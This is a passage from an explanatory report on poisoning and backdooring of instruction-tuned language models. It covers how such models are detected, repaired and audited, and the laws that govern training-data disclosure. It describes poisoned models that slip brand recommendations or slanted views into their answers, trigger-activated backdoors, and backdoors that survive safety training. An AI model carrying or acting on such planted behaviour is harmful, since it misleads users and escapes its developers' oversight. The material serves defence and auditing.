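Sun and colleagues tested all 12 of their models on three common benchmarks before and after poisoning. The average score changed by 1.0 percentage point. Nearly half of the scores went up, and the largest change, 3.4 points, was an improvement. The poisoned models had learned to put years in their poems, but none of the three benchmarks involves writing poems.

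Ordinary tuning can change scores more than poisoning does. In one comparison by Souly and colleagues, Llama answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly before tuning, 50 after tuning on clean data, and 75 after tuning on data with 100 poisoned examples. Choosing the tuned model with the higher score would therefore have meant choosing the poisoned one. Part of the drop after tuning occurred because the tuned models explained an answer where the test required a letter.

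Backdoors with a trigger phrase are just as hard to detect from a test score. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the poisoned models answered about 88% of questions correctly when the trigger was absent, the same as before.

There are exceptions. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some scored very differently on a test of truthfulness, and some became easy to jailbreak, meaning that many different prompts could get them to ignore their safety training. Either change is a good reason to investigate. But for most of these models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data, whereas 100 poisoned examples would make up only 0.1% of the 100,000-example dataset. A smaller attack might leave no such sign.

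### Tests by task and topic

A better test covers every kind of task in the training data and compares the new model's answers with those of an earlier model. For each kind, the team might collect 50 answers from both models and have software count names, places, years, brands, links, refusals and changes of language. A person then reviews whatever is much more common in the new model's answers.

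Suppose a shop normally appears in 1% of review summaries. In a test of 50 summaries, it would appear in five or more by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. If poisoned training data raised the rate to 20%, the shop would appear in five or more about 98% of the time. At 50 answers for each of 200 kinds of task, the test needs 10,000 answers from each model, which takes little compute. The software should count categories, such as calendar years, as well as single words, because some of the poisoned models in PoisonForge mentioned dozens of calendar years that were not in their training examples.

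Topic tests check for slanted treatment of particular people, companies or countries. The team asks the same question about ten similar companies and compares the tone of the answers. In one attack that Hughes and colleagues built, the model described wind power neutrally but criticised a certain businessman whenever a question touched on his company. Comparing answers about his company with answers about its rivals would reveal this, provided the team's list included his company. The team should start with subjects that someone would gain from slanting, such as its own competitors, politicians and products that users often ask about.

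Such tests work well for triggers that users meet in ordinary use. They are nearly useless against an arbitrary phrase.

### Training with and without one source

If the team suspects a source, it can train two models with the same settings, one on the whole dataset and one without that source, and give both the same tests. A team that holds its own data and records can make a clean model for comparison, which Hughes and colleagues argue an outside auditor can't expect to have.

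Two training runs never give quite the same model. When Sun and colleagues repeated their experiments with different samples of data, attack success typically varied by several percentage points. A fall from 40% to 35% after removing a source is therefore weak evidence that the source contributed to the attack, while a fall from 40% to zero is strong evidence. Removing a large repository also removes honest examples, which may itself make the model worse. Replacing them with similar examples from elsewhere makes the comparison fairer.

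The method can also locate an unknown culprit if the team already knows the symptom. With 300 contractors, the team can leave out the data from half of them, see whether the symptom disappears, and keep halving the group that seems responsible. This takes at most nine rounds. The runs by Sun and colleagues took about half an hour on one data-centre processor to go through about 6,000 examples, counting repeats. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 examples takes about eight hours, and nine rounds take about three days. The search can fail if several accounts share the attack, because both halves, or neither, may then contain enough poisoned examples to produce the symptom.

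### What backdoor scanners can do

Scanners look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The largest body of evidence on them comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. Work began in 2020, and research teams competed to tell which models were poisoned and which were clean, using models they had not seen before.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it gets much worse as models grow and works best with a set of known clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably produces a suspicious response. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on the larger models.

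The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best trigger-inversion results included 0.95 for sentiment classifiers, 0.92 for question-answering models and 1.00 for a round of large language models in 2024.

That perfect score came from an easy version of the problem. The triggers and responses in that round were fixed strings, and every backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all of which had scored 1.00, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round the detectors lost very little accuracy on weak backdoors. The result still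 matters for instruction tuning because an attack that works 40% of the time could do plenty of harm.

Some clean models had also picked up accidental shortcuts that behaved like backdoors, which led to false alarms. Detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the model, and methods built for images often needed substantial changes before they worked on text. The programme had limited opportunity to study instruction tuning and did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

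*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later scanner, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, which detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with up to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). The test also covered only backdoors with fixed responses.

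The scanner lets the model write freely and relies on memorised poisoned text appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Letting the model write freely is evidently a poor way to find a trigger that is a subject or an attitude rather than a fixed phrase.

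Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search, inserting each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 test prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, while three more sophisticated search methods never found it and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead. However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates and knew where in the prompt it belonged. Testing single tokens requires 3.6 million answers from the model, and testing every pair would require about 86 billion.

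A scan is worth running on a model from an outside supplier, where the team has no training data to inspect. For models the team trained itself, task and topic tests are a better use of limited time because they also catch unintentional errors. In both cases, a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

### Tracing a fault to one contractor

Suppose the team has released a model trained on version 1.4 of the 100,000-example dataset, and a user complains that its summaries of product reviews keep recommending the same shop. In a test, 40 of 100 summaries recommend that shop.

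The team limits the harm before looking for the cause. It can withdraw the model or, for a few days, block summaries that name the shop. It also stops using the model to write training data and sets aside users' recent conversations with it, since both could carry the recommendation into the next dataset.

A search of the training data for the shop's name finds 70 examples. The provenance records show that contractor 112, whose work first entered the dataset in version 1.3, wrote 68 of them. The lineage links show that the generating model used contractor 112's examples as patterns for 150 of its own. The team therefore withdraws everything the contractor wrote and everything derived from it, a total of 250 examples.

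That includes 32 examples by the contractor that never mention the shop. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains why partial removal is dangerous. Retraining is normally the most reliable way to make a model forget data, but it fails if unidentified poisoned examples remain, because training on them restores the backdoor. Some of the 32 may also serve a second purpose that nobody has noticed. Replacing them costs $640, at $20 each.

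Without provenance records, the same team has much worse options:

| Task | With records | Without records |
|---|---|---|
| Find the contractor's work | Search by contributor number: 100 examples | Search for the shop's name: 70 examples, with no sign of who wrote them |
| Find derived examples | Follow the lineage links: 150 more | Search for similar wording, which misses translations and thorough rewrites |
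| Withdraw the source | 250 examples, or 0.25% of the dataset | All 30,000 contractor examples, and perhaps the 20,000 generated ones |
| Replace the contractor's work at $20 an example | $2,000 | $600,000 for all contractors |
| Choose a safe earlier version | Version 1.2, the last without this contractor | Guess from file dates, or test each old model |
| Identify other affected models | List every model trained on version 1.3 or 1.4 | Ask every team that might have used the data |

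The vendor may have kept records that the developer did not, so it is worth asking before discarding half the dataset. If the vendor has none, the developer could delete the 70 visible examples and retrain, but would not know how many poisoned examples remained.

### Rolling back and retraining

If the team kept the model trained on version 1.2, it can roll back by returning that model to service within hours. Users lose whatever the newer model did better, and the team may have to repeat any security fixes made since then. The earlier model should go through the same shop test before that, in case another contributor had planted the recommendation sooner.

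The team then prepares version 1.5 without the 250 examples and retrains. It should start from the checkpoint saved before instruction tuning, because the released model has already learned from the poisoned data. The team also has to rerun any later stage, such as training on preference ratings, after removing any ratings contractor 112 supplied.

The team should have the retrained model write at least 300 review summaries. If none mentions the shop, the team can be 95% confident that the model mentions it in less than about 1% of summaries. The team should then run the usual task and topic tests, because someone who planted one behavior may have planted others. The old model and version 1.4 should be kept in restricted storage so that investigators can still examine them.

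A team can roll back to an older model only if it has prepared to do so. For each released model, it needs to keep a copy of the model, the root hash of its dataset, its training settings and a record of which older model can replace it. Rehearsing a rollback once or twice a year would show whether the older model still runs on current servers.

### Notifying people who used the data or model

Other people may have copied the dataset, tuned the model for their own purposes or trained another model on its answers. A useful notice identifies the affected dataset and model versions by hash, gives the dates when they were available, describes the behaviour, and explains how to test for it and what to use instead. It should also separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects. For example, the team may be certain that contractor examples in version 1.3 caused unwanted recommendations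 well before anyone knows whether the contractor intended this.

A developer who tuned the faulty model should start again from the repaired one, and a developer who trained a student model on the faulty model's answers should discard those answers. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the first notice should go privately to people who run the model, because publishing the phrase immediately would let anyone use it against copies not yet replaced. A public notice can follow after a fixed period to reach people the team didn't know had downloaded the files.

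### Can further training or unlearning remove a backdoor?

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers would like to repair the existing one. Further training sometimes helps a lot. Souly and colleagues took two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that answered in German after a trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. With at least 100 of these examples, attack success fell below 30%, though not to zero. Similar training brought it almost to zero in a smaller open model that had acquired its backdoor during pretraining. In both cases the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove and chose examples to counteract it.

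General safety training is less dependable. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that backdoors survived standard later training, particularly in larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that was better at removing backdoors even when the defender did not know the trigger. It adds that neither result is a general guarantee.

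Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those examples, and notes that unlearning is harder when not all the altered data is known. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers and assumed that the owner had already identified the poisoned data. Even then, success varied significantly with the kind of attack and its setting. One method stopped preserving ordinary accuracy when the number of images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

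Some newer methods don't require the team to identify the attacker's examples. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that making a language model unlearn one known backdoor can suppress others. It proposes that developers plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this will also remove unknown ones. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to design a backdoor that survives this process.

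Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger doesn't guarantee a repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling some other features suppressed the switch.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which for language models is

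F = [(ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before] × (MMLU_after / MMLU_before)

where ASR is the attack success rate and MMLU is the score on that benchmark. Suppose a repair reduces the shop's appearances from 40% of summaries to 4%, and the benchmark score slips from 70 to 68.6. Fidelity is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88, which looks good, but one summary in 25 still recommends the shop. The formula also requires a known trigger. A second backdoor that nobody has found would not affect the score.

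After several years of work on such repairs, Reese and colleagues concluded that current methods can't guarantee complete removal. A team that can identify the source and has a clean checkpoint should retrain. Targeted training or unlearning is reasonable as a temporary measure, or for an outside supplier's model that the team can't retrain. In that case, the team should keep filtering the model's output for the known behaviour and limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

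## Checking a model's training data from outside

A customer, data owner, regulator or independent assessor has to judge a model's training data without free access to it. They may want to know whether the model trained on a particular dataset, or whether anyone tampered with the data. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Proof that a model trained on a particular dataset doesn't rule out that someone poisoned the dataset beforehand, and an assessor may find a dataset clean, but the developer may then train on a different one.

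### Reading the developer's disclosures

The easiest method is to read what the developer publishes, such as a technical report or a summary that a disclosure law requires. These documents often contain little about data. Hohensinner and colleagues report that major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers' claims about training data tended to be general and unverifiable, especially for fine-tuning and later stages.

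A developer's statements about its training data are more useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. "We used high-quality human data" gives an assessor almost nothing to check. A statement such as "Contractors wrote 30,000 of the 100,000 examples, and this is the dataset's root hash" is still unverified when the developer makes it, but an assessor can test it later.

### Supervised access

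Under supervised access, an assessor examines the data or its records on the developer's computers and takes no copies away. Apart from publication, this is the most direct way for an outsider to look for tampering, because the assessor can repeat much of the dataset audit. The assessor should first recompute the root hash and then choose which examples to read. A random sample of 200 from the 100,000 examples would have only an 18% chance of including any of 100 poisoned ones. An assessor with a few days would do better to study the records, for instance to see which accounts contributed most and which examples changed after review.

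The assessor also needs evidence that the model trained on these files. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed that a data trust, an organisation that manages data for the public, ask the developer for encrypted checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The trust would repeat parts of the training and reject the record if the resulting weights differed too much from the developer's checkpoints. The paper acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to hand over such records.

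### Membership inference

If a developer ignores a data owner, the owner can only test the model. Membership inference is a way to estimate from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. Training lowers the model's loss on the texts in that set, so a simple test counts a text as training data if its average loss per token is below a chosen threshold. Some versions subtract another model's loss on the same text, to correct for text that is easy for any model to predict. Most membership inference tests need the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

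In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested 13 methods of detecting training data under realistic conditions. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on 2.15 million instruction examples, then applied preference training and reinforcement learning. They held back similar examples for comparison. The best method had an average AUC of 0.558, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averaged 0.655 on the instruction-tuning data and close to 0.5 on data from the later stages.

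Smaller datasets are much easier to detect. The AUC of one method fell from 0.927 with 20,000 training examples to 0.517 with a million. With 100,000 examples, the size of the invented dataset, the simple loss test reached 0.77, and subtracting another model's loss raised this to as much as 0.92. These methods may therefore detect a small team's data but not a large developer's.

### How a false positive arises

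A text can have a low loss because the model trained on it or because it is predictable. Zhang and colleagues compared question-answering examples with mathematics problems when the model had trained on neither set, and the loss test still separated them with an AUC of 0.949. An auditor who believed that one set was training data would have thought the test worked very well. In *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68 when the compared texts matched in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. Mismatched texts changed some methods' scores by up to 0.42.

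Similar texts cause another kind of false positive. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flagged examples that the model had never seen but that closely resembled its training examples. They imagine a court case in which an investigator presents such a test as evidence, and the accused developer discredits it by showing how often it is wrong about similar texts.

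Testing many examples together reduces random noise but doesn't correct for poorly matched comparison text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that do this on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One method compares the suspected dataset with unseen text from the same distribution. It was right in 28 of 32 tests with suitable comparison text, but with mismatched text it flagged datasets that hadn't been used in training. Another method generates its own comparison text and was right in only 12 of the same 32 tests. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, so even a perfectly matched comparison would wrongly flag about one unused dataset in ten.

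*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains why ordinary tests make weak evidence. The accuser has to show how often the test would flag a model that had not trained on the text, and an outsider can't retrain a commercial model without it to find out. A data owner who prepares in advance can avoid this problem with a canary, a random string placed in the data. The owner picks one of N equally plausible strings, such as invented order numbers, and keeps the others secret. Later, the owner ranks all N by the model's loss and claims use only if the chosen string is among the k lowest. If the model never saw the data, the string is equally likely to have any rank, so

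P(false positive) = k/N

With 1,000 strings and k = 1, that is one in 1,000 for any model. A canary can't protect data that leaked before the owner added the canary, and a developer's filters may remove it.

### Watermarks

A dataset watermark spreads a similar random signal over many examples. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) choose random pairs of words and make small edits so that each pair appears together more often, without changing the text's meaning. A model trained on the edited text tends to use the pairs together too, so the dataset's owner can check the model's ordinary answers for the watermark. The method detected the watermark at p < 0.01, even when watermarked text made up less than 5% of the tuning tokens. But 5% of the 100,000-example dataset is about 5,000 examples, which is the work of 50 contractors. The result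 therefore doesn't show that one contractor could trace 100 examples.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses a secret key to score each token in the model's answers. The average score should be 1/2 if the model never trained on the watermarked data, and a significantly higher average is evidence that it did. The test focuses on positions where several next words were plausible, because the watermark has the most influence there.

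An owner can use a watermark to detect that a model was trained on the data, but not whether anyone altered other examples. Watermarking also deliberately changes a model's behaviour through its training data, so a vendor that sells watermarked examples should disclose the watermark in the provenance record.

### Distribution Provenance Audit

If a dataset leaks without a watermark, its owner needs a test that can be applied after the leak. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed one, Distribution Provenance Audit, in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*. It looks for a distributional fingerprint, the mixture of subject matter and characteristic vocabulary that a model picks up from a whole dataset. It is meant for cases where the auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers, and where the developer may be trying to hide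 its use of the data.

The auditor collects about 2,000 answers, starting with almost empty prompts so that the auditor's own wording has little influence. Slightly altered versions of earlier answers then serve as new prompts. The auditor compares the answers with the owner's data by calculating

Δ = m / exp(kγ)

where m is their similarity in meaning, γ is the difference in their characteristic vocabulary, and k sets how much that difference counts. The audit reports use only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for Δ is above 0.5.

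The main experiments used models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, tuned with LoRA on medical reference articles, conversations between patients and doctors, or Delaware court decisions. For comparison, the researchers used an independent dataset from each field: medical flashcards, consultations written by ChatGPT, and Arizona court decisions. They also simulated developers who paraphrased the data, used only a part that the owner could not identify, or trained a student model from a teacher model tuned on the data.

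Averaged over the range of thresholds that worked well, the audit detected 95.62% of real uses and had a false-positive rate of 4.38%. The comparison methods did worse:

- A membership test that used a second model rated ChatGPT's consultations as likelier training data than the real ones whenever the developer had hidden its tracks.
- BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, found the Arizona decisions closer to the Delaware training data (0.656) than a paraphrase of that data was (0.536).
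- MAUVE, which compares meaning, gave ChatGPT's independent consultations 0.811 and the Delaware paraphrase 0.826, too close for a reliable threshold. The new measure gave them 0.587 and 0.770.

These error rates are probably optimistic. Huang and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing how the same datasets separated, and the main results include only 27 comparisons with independent data, all from three datasets. A rival clinic whose doctors write in a similar style would be a harder test. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence weakens if two datasets are statistically similar or if the owner's data is a small part of a large mixture. One contractor's 0.1% of the invented dataset would almost certainly be undetectable.

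Even at the reported rates, a positive result needs support from other evidence. If an owner tests 100 models and five of them used the data, the audit would flag about five models that used it and four that did not.

### Proof-of-training-data

A cooperative developer can offer stronger evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure a developer can use to convince a checker that particular data produced a model's weights. The paper's version is a set of tests rather than a mathematical proof, and the checker needs the data, the training code and the saved checkpoints.

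The developer first hashes every example and combines the hashes into a random seed,

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

where r is a random number. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset that fits the checkpoints afterwards. In instruction tuning, the starting weights come from an existing model, so the seed could fix only the order.

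The checker then uses the fact that a model remembers an example best just after training on it. For example d and checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

If M doesn't rise at the checkpoint where the developer says the model had just seen d, the record is suspicious. The checker can also repeat selected parts of the training and compare the resulting weights with the developer's.

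Running the new tests on 1% of the data took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training. In experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the tests exposed several kinds of false record. Undeclared extra data was harder to find because a checker can't run the memory test on examples it doesn't know about. However, the weights moved suspiciously far, and repeating that part of the training confirmed the addition. A modest amount of data added in only a few places, such as 100 poisoned examples in the invented dataset, would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues state that the method can't spot inserted backdoors.

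### Zero-knowledge proofs

In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of training too slow to be practical. Newer systems have made them possible for small tuning jobs. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. The developer commits to the examples and starting weights, then proves that each training step followed from them.

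Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds for a step of 2,048 tokens, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. If examples average 300 tokens, one pass through the 100,000-example dataset would take about 14,600 such steps, or roughly three to five days of proving. That is feasible for an important release, but Xia and colleagues list no model size for this faster system, and training all the weights would take far longer to prove.

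*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls its method a "proof of training", but the method proves how well a model scores on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. It could prevent a developer from swapping in a cleaner model for a safety test, but it doesn't cover the training data. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset, so its value depends on how carefully someone checked that dataset.

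A developer could instead train the model inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that certifies which program ran on which files. This is much faster, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Which method answers which question

| Method | Did the model train on this dataset? | Did anyone tamper with the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | The developer says so | The developer says not |
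| Supervised access | Yes, if training records link the data to the model | Partly, through samples and records |
| Membership inference | Weak evidence | No |
| Canaries and watermarks | Strong evidence, if the owner added them beforehand | No |
| Distribution Provenance Audit | Moderate evidence for a large share of the data | No |
| Proof-of-training-data | Strong evidence, except for small additions | Only large undeclared changes to the data |
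| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | Only changes made after the developer committed to the data |
| Complete release | Yes, if others can reproduce the training | Partly, because anyone can search |

An assessor can combine two methods to check both the quality of a dataset and whether the model was trained on it alone. Inspecting the sealed dataset under supervision gives some evidence that it is sound, and a zero-knowledge proof then shows that the developer trained on that version and added nothing.

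### What complete release permits

If a model is fully open, an auditor can simply search its declared training data for a given text. Shi and colleagues found that, of the open models they considered, only the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 gave complete access to data from all three stages of training. They indexed each OLMo 2 model's full training data and rejected any supposedly unseen text if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the index.

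Complete release also lets outsiders repeat the training. The WildTrace researchers could leave chosen examples out of training because they had the base model and the data, though they needed 32 data-centre processors. An outsider who distrusts one source could likewise train a model without it and compare it with the original. Publication doesn't prove that the developer used the released files. Repeating the training can confirm this only approximately, because two training runs never give identical weights.

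Developers have good reasons not to publish all their training data. Users' conversations may contain medical details or other people's names, and nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded. Competitors could get contractors' expensive examples for free. Attackers could see which repositories the developer relies on and what its filters let through, then tailor malicious examples to both.

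Secrecy gives only partial protection, however. Someone who contributes to a public repository can poison it without seeing the rest of the training data. Outsiders can also extract training data by querying the model. Huang and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the personal details in some training data this way.

The objections are strongest for private conversations and weakest for data that is already public. For the 100,000-example dataset, the developer could publish the exact versions of the 40,000 public examples and release the 20,000 model-written ones with their prompts. The other 40,000 came from contractors and users. An assessor could inspect these under supervision and check them against a root hash published before training.

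## Who is responsible under law, standards and contracts

Six parties can affect the 100,000-example dataset and the models trained on it: the people who made the public datasets, the site that hosts them, the vendor that recruits the contractors, the model's developer, any company that fine-tunes the finished model, and the deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use). Most of their legal duties fall on developers, and these concern disclosing where data came from much more than preventing tampering. Only one of the binding rules covered here mentions data poisoning, a provision of the European Union's AI Act that doesn't apply until December 2027.

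### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Applies since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 15 and 25 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and some of their suppliers | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Applies since 1 January 2026, with an appeal pending |
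| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Applies since 15 August 2023 |
| China's GB/T 45674 and GB/T 45652 | Organisations that annotate or process training data | Voluntary, in effect since 1 November 2025 |
| US security guidance and ISO/IEC 5259 | Anyone who chooses to follow them | Voluntary |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital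 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A high-risk system on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on a new dataset counts as a significant design change. A provider that plans to rely on the exemption should get legal advice before replacing its training data.

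### Dataset authors and hosting sites

Someone who publishes a free dataset must respect copyright and data protection law, but has almost no legal duty to keep the dataset free of tampering. AB 2013 applies to developers of AI systems. The AI Act requires some suppliers to help the makers of high-risk systems, but it exempts those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence.

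Hosting sites also have few relevant duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content, but a dataset that teaches a model to recommend a certain shop may not be illegal. None of the rules in the table requires a host to verify a publisher's identity, keep old versions or warn people that a file they downloaded has since been replaced. GitHub acts voluntarily when it retires the name of a popular repository.

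Official advice gives dataset authors more responsibility. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends that people who compile datasets from web addresses attach a hash to each item. An author who ignores this advice faces no penalty, so the team that downloads the data has to do most of the checking.

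### Model developers in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. They must still publish the summary.

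The summary must follow a template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. If the 100,000-example dataset were part of a general-purpose model's training data, the developer would have to disclose the following:

| Part of the dataset | Minimum public disclosure |
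|---|---|
| 40,000 public examples | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| 30,000 contractor examples | A narrative description |
| 10,000 user examples | Whether the developer used such data, and which of its products collected it |
| 20,000 generated examples | The name of the generating model if it is on the market, or a description if it isn't |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used for training. If the model was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset would need more than 150 billion tokens to count as large. At 300 tokens each, all 40,000 public examples come to 12 million tokens, so even as a single dataset they would be 12,500 times too small. The developer could therefore describe them in general terms without naming their source dataset.

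The template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, the number of contributors, hashes, review results or tests for poisoning. The developer reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A developer that bought a private dataset has to name it only if the dataset's existence is publicly known.

The European Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they may leave gaps if they explain why they can't obtain the information.

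The confidential documentation is more useful for data integrity. It must describe the provenance of the data and how the developer obtained it, filtered it and tried to detect unsuitable sources. Regulators can request this documentation, but customers and the public can't.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists adversarial testing, reporting of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity. Article 55, which sets out these duties, doesn't mention data poisoning. But *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes training data among the places where an attack or an accident can change a model's output. On that view, adequate cybersecurity should include protecting the training files.

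The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. A developer that finds 100 poisoned examples before release therefore doesn't have to report them as a serious incident, even if the same vendor supplied other developers. This is a serious gap, because those developers would benefit most from an early warning.

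### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's law requires a developer to post documentation about training data on its website before making a generative AI system available to Californians, whether free or paid. *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists 12 items for this documentation. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies.

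An earlier draft of California's AB 2013 would have been slightly more useful for tracing problems. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 2013* analysis, it required developers to describe any cleaning or modification of the data and to give the dates they first and last used each dataset. Under the current law, developers must say only whether they modified the data and for what purpose, and must give only the date of first use. If an outsider learns that someone tampered with a dataset in June, a first-use date in March doesn't show whether the developer was still using it.

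*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's training-data disclosure law has no minimum company size, no general exemption for open models and no penalties of its own. A legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance.

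xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop enforcement in late 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. It argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. It also says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that it is requiring only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In July 2026 the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting the state's position. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should review laws requiring accurate product information less strictly.

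On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling was closer than that criticism implies. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction normally requires more than a possibility.

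The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand such information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a decision in xAI's favour wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Developers have to comply with the law until a court orders otherwise.

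### Do disclosure rules protect against tampering?

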